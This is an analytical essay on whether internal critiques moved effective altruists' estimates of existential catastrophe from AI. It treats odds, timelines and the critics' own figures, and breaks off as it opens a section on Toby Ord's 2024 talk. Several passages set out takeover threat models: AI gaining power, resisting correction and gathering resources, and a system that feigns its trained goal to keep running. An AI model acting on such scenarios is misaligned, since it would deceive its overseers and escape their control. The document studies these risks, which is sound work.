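# Did Internal Critiques Change Effective Altruists' Estimates of AI Catastrophe?

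## What the estimates measure and how to tell what moved them

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Since about 2020, several of its best-known writers, and the funders close to them, have estimated the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will destroy humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. Over the same years, other people in and around the movement have argued that these estimates are too high. Such an argument is an internal critique if it comes from someone inside effective altruism, or if one of the movement's institutions commissioned it, funded it or gave it a prize. The question is whether these critiques changed anyone's estimate.

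Money hangs on the answer. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead announced a prize competition for the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that soon collapsed along with its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He wrote that if the fund had AI wrong, finding out would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. A funder who spends on the strength of a probability needs some reason to trust it, and the usual reason, a track record, is missing here. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable: tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is a poor plan when the forecast is that everyone dies. One of the few checks left is to watch what people do with their estimates when a good counterargument turns up. If they never budge, the estimates probably owe more to temperament than to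 evidence, and they make weak guides for spending. (The argument has to be new to them as well as good. Someone who had already taken it into account has no reason to move on reading it again.)

### Probability as a fair bet

Beckstead anticipated a sceptic asking whether the fund's probabilities rest on detailed models with strong empirical support. He answered, "No. They are what we would consider fair betting odds." On this reading, a person who says 10% would be equally willing to buy or sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens.

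The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the main argument that such prices should follow the ordinary rules of probability. Anyone whose prices break the rules is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together lose money whatever happens. The argument has critics, but it is the standard reason for multiplying one person's probabilities together and expecting that person to accept the product.

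Bets on the end of the world are peculiar because the winner would have little chance to spend the money. A man in Britain placed one during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this problem by defining a person's probability by the price they regard as fair for a bet, whether or not they ever make it, but outsiders still have only the person's word for that price. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, says that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling." The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to governments using such estimates but grants that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation is a private decision-maker, so that objection leaves it free to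 use the numbers, though this doesn't show that they are any good.

### Which catastrophe, and by what route

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. The idea in its current form comes largely from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an irreversible dystopia. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of the potential be gone and very little remain. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions and finds the notion still not completely clear. The popular shorthand "p(doom)" is even looser. Some people use it to mean extinction, as Axios points out, and others include losing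 control of society. A person who gave 10% for extinction in one year and 20% for catastrophe in another may not have changed their mind.

The term "AI risk" is ambiguous in a second way. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, separates misuse, such as a bad actor using AI to mount a biological attack, from loss of control, where AI systems pursue goals that their makers never intended. Beckstead drew a similar line between losing control to AI and people with an edge in AI abusing their power, and the probability of catastrophe he published covered only loss of control. Someone's total estimate of AI risk can therefore rise because they have become more worried about misuse, even if a critique lowered their estimate of the risk from loss of control that same year.

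### Timelines times conditional risk

The worst confusion is over what period an estimate covers. The post *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects that "p(doom)" can refer to the probability of death within ten years, within two centuries, or shortly after some kind of AI arrives, assuming it does. That AI is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work. Open Philanthropy (2023), the largest funder associated with effective altruism and since renamed Coefficient Giving, adds that it must do so at about human cost or less. A person's timelines are their probabilities for when AGI or something similarly powerful will arrive.

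A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that AGI arrives by a given date. An unconditional estimate counts in the chance that it never arrives by then. One line of arithmetic connects them:

**unconditional estimate = P(AGI by the date) × conditional estimate**

This assumes that no weaker AI could cause the catastrophe. Beckstead made that true by definition, since any AI that ended humanity's prospects would count as AGI under his rules. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy also both set a deadline for AGI but none for the catastrophe, which matters little if the catastrophe follows soon after AGI, but more if it takes decades.

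A hypothetical forecaster in 2021 gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, so the unconditional estimate is 4%. Two years later, after some impressive new models, the forecaster raises the chance of AGI by 2070 to 80% but keeps the conditional risk at 10%. The unconditional estimate doubles to 8%, though the forecaster's view of how dangerous AGI would be has not changed. If a critic had also persuaded the forecaster during those two years to lower the conditional risk to 5%, the unconditional estimate would be 80% × 5%, or 4%, the same as in 2021. Anyone who looked only at the unconditional estimate would conclude that nothing had happened, even though the critic had halved the forecaster's estimate of the conditional risk.

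In a May 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a version with a boat, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles downriver, and you think any waterfall there has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile on, you will probably not see a sign that says "No waterfall", and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%. The rise is rational even though you can predict it today.

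Since P(AGI) cannot exceed one, shorter timelines alone cannot push an unconditional estimate above the conditional estimate the person started with. If the invented forecaster had gone from 4% to 20%, the conditional estimate would have had to rise too. This test works only when a person has published both P(AGI) and the conditional estimate, and often one is missing. Beckstead gave 15% for catastrophe conditional on AGI by 2070, 20% for AGI by 2043 and 60% for AGI by 2100. He gave no figure for AGI by 2070, but it must lie between 20% and 60%, which puts his unconditional estimate between 3% and 9%.

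The two factors can also move together. If AGI comes sooner, people have less time to make it safe, so news that shortens timelines may also raise the conditional estimate. Separating the factors arithmetically doesn't explain why each one moved.

### Measuring a change in odds

Odds measure changes in these estimates better than percentage points do. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Under this rule, evidence that is three times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it is not triples a person's odds, wherever they started. A person at 1% goes to about 3%, a person at 10% to 25%, and a person at 50% to 75%. All three gave the evidence the same weight, but they moved by about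 2, 15 and 25 percentage points, which makes the last person look far more impressionable than the first.

Changes measured in percentage points mislead most when probabilities are small. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is 0.09 percentage points, as Carlsmith notes, but it is also a tenfold increase. Someone with consistent beliefs who started at 0.01% should have been at least 90% sure that their estimate would never reach 0.1%.

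### Four hypotheses

There are four simple accounts of what people did with their estimates after the critiques appeared. In the last one, "capability news" means public evidence that AI systems can do more than before, such as a model release or a solved benchmark.

| Hypothesis | Direction | Timing | Reasons people state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the critics | The conditional estimate falls, or P(AGI) falls if the critique was about timelines | After the person read the critique | The critique, or its argument in other words |
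| Away from the critics | The same number rises | After the person read the critique | The weakness of the critique |
| No movement | The same answer to the same question | No change to date | A rebuttal, or silence |
| Tracking capability news | The unconditional estimate rises, mostly through timelines; it falls if progress disappoints | After a release or a result, whatever the critics were publishing | Particular systems, or shorter timelines |

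The second and fourth rows both predict rising estimates, so the direction of a change can't distinguish them. The timing of the change helps a little, and people's stated reasons help more. A critique can reasonably push a reader away from its conclusion, because if a capable sceptic has tried hard to refute an argument and found only a weak objection, that is some evidence for the argument.

The fourth hypothesis describes a pattern Carlsmith says he has seen in other people and in himself, in which many people who were not worried become much more worried after trying a new model like GPT-4. He thinks much of this is a mistake, because someone who expected the model to be that good learns little from its release. Even so, people may well have reacted this way. Interviews by Hadshar and her colleagues give some reason to doubt the hypothesis. Several of the six AI researchers they interviewed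 said that observed behaviour in AI systems was only a small part of their reasons for concern about power-seeking AI, and that conceptual arguments weighed more. If that is how worried people think, a new model should change their timelines and leave their conditional estimates roughly alone, and a good philosophical objection should do the reverse.

More than one explanation can be true of the same person. For example, the hypothetical forecaster's timelines shortened while a critic was persuading them about conditional risk.

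### What counts as evidence of a changed mind

Even people who publish estimates may do so only two or three times in five years, and other events in between can also change their minds. Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk that accepted work published between 23 September 2022 and 31 May 2023. OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period. If a reader of the essays had a different estimate in June 2023 than in September 2022, the dates alone would not show whether the essays or the chatbots caused the change.

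Rounding hides small changes. Most people give these estimates to one digit, so someone who moves from 11% to 9% after reading a critique may say "about 10%" both times, even though the odds have fallen by a fifth. Estimates are also noisy. Carlsmith reports that on some days he cannot see how things could go well, and on others he finds the case for doom oddly specific. A modest difference between two interviews may reflect only this kind of variation.

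A group's average estimate can also change because its membership changed, even if nobody revised their own estimate. The judges of Open Philanthropy's contest had conditional estimates ranging from about 5% to about 50%. On a panel of ten, replacing one person at the bottom of that range with one at the top would raise the average by 4.5 percentage points. The problem is larger in surveys that have different respondents each time.

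Critics also disagreed about whether estimates were too high or too low. The sceptics argued for lower numbers, but Beckstead offered prizes for arguments that moved his estimate of conditional risk in either direction, and he thought Carlsmith's estimate, the best known at the time, was "perhaps somewhat low". An estimate that didn't change may have faced strong arguments on both sides. People can also revise their estimates for reasons unrelated to critics or new models. One commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* observes that the number depends on what society does about the risk, so it could fall because governments acted. The post itself suggests that some people may give a high number to show which side they are on.

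A critique can also change an expert's view without changing their probability estimate. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) divides an expert's view into three shares that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert with shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives a probability of 25%. So does an expert with shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, who knows almost nothing but divides the little certainty they have in the same ratio. A good critique might move an expert from the first position to the second, which ought to matter a great deal to a funder, but the published estimate would still be 25%. Open Philanthropy allowed for something like this when it told entrants that an essay could inform its judges by clarifying a concept, even if nobody's probability changed.

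The best evidence, then, is one person answering the same question twice, with a date on each answer and a stated reason for the difference. Keeping the person and question the same rules out changes in the sample and the wording, and the dates rule out causes that came after the second answer. Only the stated reason can separate causes that arrived in the same month, so it deserves the most weight, even though people don't always know why they changed their minds and may prefer to cite a respectable argument rather than their mood. Sometimes the reason is neither a critique nor progress in AI. Carlsmith, who more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after publishing it, allows that new evidence may have justified the change, but also suggests that he "was just wrong".

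## The main critiques and what their authors' own numbers did

The people who argued that the estimates were too high had estimates of their own, so we can check whether their objections changed those too. If an objection should lower a worried reader's estimate, we would expect it to have lowered the critic's own. Leaving aside reviews of single reports and essays written for prizes, the main critics are Ben Garfinkel, Katja Grace, Nuño Sempere and David Thorstad. They disputed different steps of the argument, and only some of them thought the risk was small.

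### The classic accident story

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, told a conference of effective altruists in London that the published case for worrying about AI was thinner than their interest in it suggested. Most of that case came from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and earlier essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the basic story they shared, a single AI system jumps far ahead of every other system and every human in ability. Its makers give it a simple goal, which it pursues in ways they never intended. In the stock example, the goal is to make paperclips, and the system takes over the world's resources to make more of them.

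Garfinkel doubted the jump because nobody had shown why one system should pull so far ahead so quickly. He also thought the story was wrong to have the AI become brilliant before it receives a goal. Loosely speaking, machine learning researchers choose the feedback first, and the system grows more capable under it. If that order holds, they have some chance of spotting a bad goal while the system is still weak. Finally, he doubted that human preferences must be too subtle for a machine to follow just because nobody can write them down. Engineers had already trained machines to recognise faces and fly helicopters, and nobody can write down exactly how to do those things either.

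He also objected that a technology can transform the world without giving anyone much influence over the result. It isn't obvious that an Englishman in 1780 could have done much to make the industrial revolution go well for people today. This objection is a reason to spend less on AI, but someone could accept it fully and still think catastrophe likely.

The best reply to the point about preferences is that an AI may learn people's preferences very well without sharing them. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop, explained the problem in her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?* Suppose a developer trains a system to identify cats. The resulting system might value identifying cats, or it might value something else and have worked out that identifying cats keeps it running. Both systems would behave the same way in training, so training cannot distinguish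 between them. Grace called this an important argument that she did not understand very well.

Garfinkel returned to the subject in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, released in 2020. He spent the longest part explaining why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* compelling, though he still rated AI safety a high priority. He then took questions from readers online in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. One reader suggested that the jump in capability need not be very big, because the first AI to be clearly more general than a human might dominate even a world already full of powerful but narrow systems.

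Another reader was pessimistic about AI, but mostly for reasons the classic arguments did not capture, and had been pointing out flaws in those arguments for years. Garfinkel had said in 2018 that many people who worked on AI safety gave reasons that nobody had published. Someone who relies on such reasons has no cause to lower their estimate when the published arguments fail. But in the same talk Garfinkel warned against "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for the interest keep changing. He thought this might indicate motivated reasoning. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart, because in both cases the estimate stays the same while the reasons given for it are new.

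### Goals and takeover

*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a response to the 2018 talk, singled out the field's lack of good critics as the talk's most important lesson. Prominent sceptics in machine learning, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth much of their time. Grace came closer to providing good criticism. She discussed weak points in the case for AI risk in a July 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, and published a long list of them the following year.

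In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) divided the usual argument into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be terrible by human standards, and systems with terrible goals will probably end up in control. She looked for weaknesses in each claim.

The danger in the first claim comes from utility maximisers, agents that always take whatever action scores best on a fixed scale of outcomes. Such an agent has a reason to want control of nearly everything, because nearly everything could help it score a little higher. But perfect maximisation is computationally impossible, so every real system falls short of it to some degree. Grace imagines a range that starts with an ordinary thermostat, then one that cleverly opens and shuts the windows and, much further along, one that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68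 degrees. Businesses will pay for some of this initiative, but if maximisers do great damage whenever their goals are slightly off, they will also do smaller damage to their owners, and customers will want something tamer. Grace points out that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

On the second claim, Grace accepts that an AI's values will not match ours exactly and asks how close they have to be. Humans differ in their values too, and most of us could live with a future that some other human chose. Yudkowsky had argued that value is "fragile". For example, if a list of human values left out boredom, the ideal future according to that list might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but a system trained on thousands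 of photographs almost never does, and the errors it makes tend to be small.

The third set of objections is that people credit too much of human dominance to individual intelligence and too little to accumulated knowledge and trade. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average ability in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than a person should therefore not be expected to out-invent a civilisation. People will also have AI tools of their own, which narrows the gap further.

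Grace did not present these gaps as refutations, and said she might think a given gap could probably be filled. For each one, she sketched what the world might look like if it mattered. One sketch, in which demand is mostly for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E that transform an input without pursuing any goal in the world, has held up poorly. Companies now sell agents, and Grace said in a later interview that people were already trying to build them.

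Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied point by point within weeks, in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They thought, among other things, that the potential gap between human values and an AI's was larger than people commonly acknowledge. A different objection seems stronger: Grace's sketches describe worlds that have not ended yet, which does not show that those worlds are safe. One reader suggested asking whether humanity would be lastingly secure in each of them, and put the overall risk at 80%.

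In her 2023 talk, Grace answered that most of the time things don't seem existentially safe, and that it is too much to demand a story in which we are definitely fine forever. That is a fair complaint about the standard of proof, but it does less to defend her objections about power, because she conceded in her 2022 essay that AI systems might take control in the long run as they grow stronger. Those objections mainly show that a takeover would be slow, which lowers estimates of the risk by a near date but may barely change estimates with no deadline.

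### Distrust of the estimating itself

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (January 2023), the forecaster Sempere mostly left the details of AI alone and asked whether the process that produced the high estimates deserved trust. He was questioning estimates such as 80% by 2070, and had recently met someone at a social event who said 96%.

Sempere's most effective complaint is that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable group has spent years looking for arguments that it isn't. A colleague in Samotsvety, his forecasting group, compared this to Christian apologetics. People who find the whole idea absurd work on other things instead of writing about it, so even a fair-minded reader will find more arguments for it than against it. Sempere also noticed that people who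 moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and he suspected that social pressure there was part of the reason.

He also distrusted the concepts. Many of the arguments he had absorbed concerned idealised reasoning machines that look little like current systems, and he was unsure which of them still applied. Others hold only for arbitrarily powerful AI. He agreed that such an AI would be dangerous, but it doesn't follow that the first AI to exceed human ability would be. He also thought AI might be only as transformative as the industrial revolution, in which case people would adapt.

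One of the remedies he proposed to his forecasting group was to separate what an argument implies from how far one trusts it:

**overall estimate = P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument unsound) × risk if unsound**

Suppose an argument implies an 80% risk, and a reader who has found no mistake in it gives it a 25% chance of being sound. If the reader would put the risk at 4% were the argument unsound, their overall estimate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%, or 23%.

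Sempere also thought that catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, which favours multiplying probabilities and getting a lower number. The best reply is that the answer depends on which outcome one breaks into steps. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the reviewer complains that Carlsmith considers how we might fall into catastrophe, when he could have considered how we might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If five steps each have an 80% chance, the chance of all five happening is about 33%. The risk is then about 33% if disaster requires all five steps, but about 67% if safety requires them. Sempere knew of a similar objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and wanted to give it some weight without treating it as settled.

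His Samotsvety colleague admitted that the argument about selection would have applied equally to any contrarian scientific theory in its early days, including those that turned out to be right. It is a reason to discount the arguments for AI risk, but it doesn't establish by how much.

The philosopher Thorstad argues in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* that prominent estimates of existential risk, from climate change as well as AI, rest on evidence too weak to support them. On AI, he most strongly challenges the claim that advanced systems would seek power over humans. The natural reply is that weak evidence for a danger doesn't show that the danger is small, so someone who finds the case for AI risk badly underdeveloped could remain unsure and still put the risk at 5%.

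Thorstad's scepticism about spending does not depend on a low probability, though. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he also argues that if existential risk is high, humanity's future will probably be short whatever we do this century, so halving this century's risk gains less than it seems to. If the risk is low, halving it removes only a little risk.

### Did the critics move?

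In 2020 Garfinkel put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. He had said in the 80,000 Hours interview that his estimate had fallen by about a factor of ten. A questioner inferred that he had started at between 1% and 10%, and he agreed that this was roughly right. The keeper of a database of such estimates told him his was the second lowest in it, after that of James Fodor, a critic of Ord. Garfinkel still thought the risk was more than high enough to justify a lot of work.

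Garfinkel's estimate clearly fell because, he said, the classic arguments had stopped convincing him. He recorded the interview about a year before its release, so the fall had happened by about 2019. His later review of Carlsmith's report put the risk by 2070 at 0.4%, a figure that also appears in *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* That estimate answers a narrower question, but it is well within his earlier range. It seems to be his last public estimate.

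Garfinkel believed others had come to share his view. He remembered people wondering, a few years before 2020, whether a student starting a doctorate in machine learning would finish before AGI arrived. He thought belief in sudden jumps and very short timelines had since declined across the community, partly because of a 2018 post by the researcher Paul Christiano arguing against a fast takeoff. The post's influence puzzled him, because Christiano could have made the same argument ten years earlier. If Garfinkel remembered correctly, an internal critique changed many people's minds before most of the well-known estimates existed.

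But as another participant in the discussion remembered it, few individuals had changed their minds in any major way, and the average had shifted because younger researchers arrived who agreed with Christiano from the start. A third participant, one of those younger researchers, sided with Garfinkel. Nobody produced dated estimates, so the conflicting accounts rest on memory.

Grace's estimate is harder to reconcile with her reputation as a critic. In *Will AI end everything?*, published a few months after her list of holes in the case for AI risk, she put the overall probability of doom at 19%. She counted as doom AI either killing everyone or taking the long-run future out of human control, and she set no deadline.

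Most of Grace's figure came from a rough model of what she calls cognitive labour, meaning useful thinking of any kind. She guessed that 28% of AI thinking would happen inside agents, that agents would spend half of it on their own goals, and that half of those goals would be bad. That makes 7% of the total. She also guessed that agents would capture a fifth of the thinking done by other AI systems, and half of that adds another 7%. On these guesses, about 14% of AI thinking serves bad goals, but this average doesn't show how often bad goals would get more thinking than good ones. In a fuller version of the model, which let the guesses vary, that happened in 27% of possible worlds. Grace lowered this to 18% because agents with different bad goals would get in each other's way and because AI systems might not be allowed to own anything. Including routes to disaster outside the model, her total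 was 19%, which she warned the audience she might change the next day.

Grace also estimated the risk by 2040 in an interview for *AI Probability Trees*. She gave a 50% chance of AI that could run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff. If that happened, she saw a 70% chance that agents would control most of the resources and then a 90% chance that they would achieve their goals. She put the share with bad goals at 50%, and allowing for a possible delay through policy lowered the total slightly, to about 15%. This doesn't show that she had become less worried, since 15% by 2040 may well imply more than 19% with no deadline. She does not appear to have published a number since, but in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) recommended a podcast version of her own case that AI is an existential risk.

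In the interview, Grace first put the share of agents with bad goals at 25%, felt that this made the results too low, and changed it to 50%. Her original answer would have put the chance of doom at about 7%. The second part of her 2022 list is about whether AI goals will be bad, and here she revised her answer to that question to fit her sense of the total. This is legitimate, since if a chain of guesses leads somewhere implausible, one of the guesses is probably wrong. But it means an objection to a single step may not change the final number, because the person can compensate by adjusting another step, or the same one.

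Sempere ended his post with an estimate of about 10% for doom and about 40% that building advanced, power-seeking AI systems would become possible and affordable by 2070. He did not give his earlier estimates, so the post does not show whether they changed. If both figures share the 2070 date, and doom requires such systems, they imply a risk of about 25% once such systems can be built. That would be high for a sceptic, and much of his optimism would come from doubting that they will be feasible by 2070. He called himself sceptical by comparison with people at 80%, but he seems more worried than Garfinkel.

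Thorstad is at the far skeptical end. Others attribute to him an estimate of one in five million, which he later said was still too generous, though he doubts that producing such estimates makes sense. Taken literally, the figure is extraordinarily confident. By the rule Carlsmith applies to small probabilities, anyone who holds it should see at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of ever raising their estimate to 10%, whatever AI systems do in the meantime. Few people could defend that much confidence on any disputed question. Thorstad's doubt about such estimates suggests a more charitable reading, in which the number expresses how weak he finds the case rather than the odds at which he would bet. On that reading, his later remark is a small move towards even less concern, but there is no second number to measure it by.

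A more recent sceptic moved the other way. Robins (2025) wrote *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why* after a live debate with Liron Shapira, who thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone within our lifetimes. Shapira presents the case for doom as a "Doom Train" of eleven claims. Robins gave each claim a probability, then cut the result sharply to allow for considerations outside the argument. About a year later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* raised his estimate more than fivefold. (The later post gives the old figure as 3.38%.) Robins had become somewhat more worried about several of the claims, and fast progress in AI had reinforced his expectations. But most of the rise came from his decision that the cut, which had shrunk the risk by more than a factor of ten, had been a mistake. His new estimate before any such adjustment was 42.22%.

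### How much a critic's own change proves

The fall in Garfinkel's estimate is good evidence that the classic arguments had contributed substantially to at least one informed person's estimate, and that examining them closely could remove most of that contribution. It is weaker evidence about how other people should respond, because Sempere's complaint about selection also applies to the sceptics. Someone who studies an argument and loses faith in it has a critique to publish, while someone who studies it and stays at 10% usually writes nothing. Critics whose estimates fell will therefore be easy to find even if the typical careful reader's estimate did not change.

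The gap between Garfinkel and Grace is more informative because they share several objections. Both doubt that human preferences are too subtle for machines to learn, and Garfinkel recommended Grace's writing to anyone who wanted reasons to doubt sudden jumps. Yet Grace's 19% is more than twenty times Garfinkel's highest figure when measured in odds. Garfinkel's estimate covers only a century, which may explain some of the gap but probably not most of it. An objection can remove one reason for worry without settling how much worry should remain. Garfinkel still thought that AI will be very powerful and could go wrong in ways nobody has described well, and he put that risk at 1% or less. Grace could accept much of the same criticism and still think that bad agents have a fair chance of winning.

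Robins's estimate had been low because of the outside discount, which is similar to the one Sempere recommends, and not because of the sceptics' arguments about AI. Its rise is therefore little evidence against those arguments. Such a discount can outweigh everything a person believes about goals and takeovers, and they can quickly drop it if they decide that the method was wrong. Sempere saw a related problem in his own position. He worried that he could no longer learn from other people's arguments about AI because he had decided in advance to distrust the process that produced them. He listed some things that could still change his mind, including whether predictions about AI progress came true, the views of people he trusted for other reasons, and time spent trying the latest models himself.

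## Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate from 2020 to 2026

Toby Ord's case is a good test of whether the critics changed anyone's views besides their own. He estimated the risk from AI at one in ten in 2020, a detailed critique of that estimate appeared the same year, and he has publicly revisited the subject several times since. He does not seem to have published a second estimate, so most of the evidence comes from his comments on the components of the first.

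### How Ord reached one in ten

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, both in *The Precipice* and in 80,000 Hours' *#72*, a podcast interview from the week the book came out. Unaligned AI accounted for most of that risk, at one in ten. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each.

Ord described his reasoning for the AI figure as very rough. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there was about a one-in-two chance that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task would arrive in the coming century. If they did arrive, he thought there was about a one-in-five chance that humanity would lose its future to them, which makes the overall risk about one in ten.

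Ord's one-in-two estimate relies on a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers. In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an article about the book's argument on AI, he reports that on average they gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. But a footnote in the book adds that some respondents were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and they gave a 50% chance by 2138. For the century after 2020, the answers about tasks imply a chance above one in two and those about occupations imply a chance below it, so one in two is a fair compromise, but it was a rough estimate from the start.

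Ord offered an argument for the one in five but no calculation. He argued that humans run the planet because of their mental abilities, so if they build something that surpasses them in almost every domain, they should expect to lose that position unless they have a very good plan for keeping control. He doubted that they would have one. Nobody knew how to write human values into the reward that an AI learns to pursue, and an AI pursuing the wrong reward would resist correction and gather resources. This argument is a reason to think that things could go badly, but choosing 20% rather than 5% or 50% takes judgement. Ord told readers that his probabilities reflected more than the arguments in the book because he could not fit everything he knew into a few pages.

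### How precise the figure is, and which risks it covers

Ord asked readers to treat his figures as showing the right order of magnitude, and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%. If the chance of AGI stays at one in two, the estimate of risk given AGI could range from about 7% to 60%.

Ord also assumed that people would take the dangers more seriously as these grew, whereas many estimates of future risk assume that everyone carries on as they are. He said that his figures would have been substantially higher without this assumption. He compared humanity to someone heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, but who will probably take one out before pulling the trigger. Good news about governance should therefore lower his estimate only if it is better than he already expected in 2020.

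It is less clear which disasters Ord was counting. He spends most of the book's discussion of AI on a system that seizes control in pursuit of its own goals, which he considered the most plausible route to catastrophe. He also mentions people gradually handing over power to machines, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. But his table of risks has only one row for AI, and he does not seem to have said whether it includes those other routes. One early reader suggested more candidates, such as an AI that faithfully serves a malicious owner, or one with no goals of its own that destabilises nuclear strategy. Ord's total for AI must be higher than one in ten if that figure covers only a takeover, but if it includes the other routes too, his estimate of the takeover risk that critics dispute must be lower.

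Ord wrote that a reader who put the risk at one in a hundred was not so far from his own one in ten, because it doesn't take all that much evidence to move someone from one figure to the other. (The odds differ by a factor of eleven.) He added that the two might not differ much in practice either, since a risk of one in a hundred would still be a key global priority. So a critic could persuade Ord to lower his estimate substantially without changing much of what he recommends.

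### Fodor's one in two thousand

In an essay published in 2020, James Fodor argued for a much lower estimate of the risk from AI than Ord's. He broke the estimate into four steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them. He told readers not to take the results very seriously, and offered them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. One commenter who disputed the essay's section on AI gave their own probabilities for the same four steps.

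| Step | Fodor | Commenter |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything arrives this century | 50% | 80% |
| It has the power to take over | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to take over | 10% | 30% |
| It wipes out humanity or keeps control for good | 10% | 99% |
| **All four** | **0.05%** | **about 1.2%** |

Fodor's total estimate is one in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's. The whole gap comes from their estimates of the chance of catastrophe if AGI is developed, which are about 20% for Ord and 0.1% for Fodor. Both put the chance of AGI itself at one in two. This is odd, because Fodor argues at length that AI researchers have a poor record of predicting their own field and no training in doing so. He also thought that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had limits that only substantially new ideas could overcome.

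Fodor doubted that intelligence matters most in gaining the power to take over. Like Katja Grace two years later, he credited human power largely to cooperation and accumulated knowledge, since human intelligence has hardly changed in ten thousand years. Ord had cited Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who gained a large share of global power. Fodor replied that they did so by capturing existing institutions through oratory, scheming or military skill, not by sheer intellect, and that an AI without a body would struggle to inspire the loyalty and fear they relied on. The commenter thought the lack of a body was a weak objection, since most people were socializing through laptop screens that year.

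Fodor also argued that Ord's account of motive fits only one kind of AI, a system that learns to maximise a reward. People often settle for what is good enough, or act out of habit, and an AI might do the same. He thought researchers would probably simulate a whole human brain before they built AGI by other means, in which case they could teach the simulation values much as parents teach children.

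Fodor's last step has the least support. He argues that an AI in charge of the world could change its goals over time, as people do, so a bad situation need not be permanent. That is possible, but he concedes it is irrelevant if the AI has already killed everyone. It also seems strange to expect that a system with the means and motive to subjugate humanity would relent nine times out of ten. Giving this step a probability close to one would raise Fodor's total to about 0.5%, within the range Ben Garfinkel gave when he disagreed with Ord.

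The commenter also objected that Fodor's steps describe a single AI taking over, while the more worrying case involves many systems that together have both the motive and the means. Merging motive and means into one step, at 10%, raised the commenter's own total from about 1% to about 8%, close to Ord's figure. The commenter's beliefs about AI were the same in both calculations, and the choice of steps made more difference to the total than most of the arguments about those steps.

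Ord does not appear to have answered the essay in public. Fodor had complained that nobody could properly scrutinise a figure that rested partly on knowledge Ord had not written down. This limits any critique of the book, because refuting every argument in the chapter on AI would not address whatever Ord left out.

### The February 2024 talk

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord told a conference of effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area how the main risks had changed in the roughly five years since he finished *The Precipice*. On AI, he picked out three developments.

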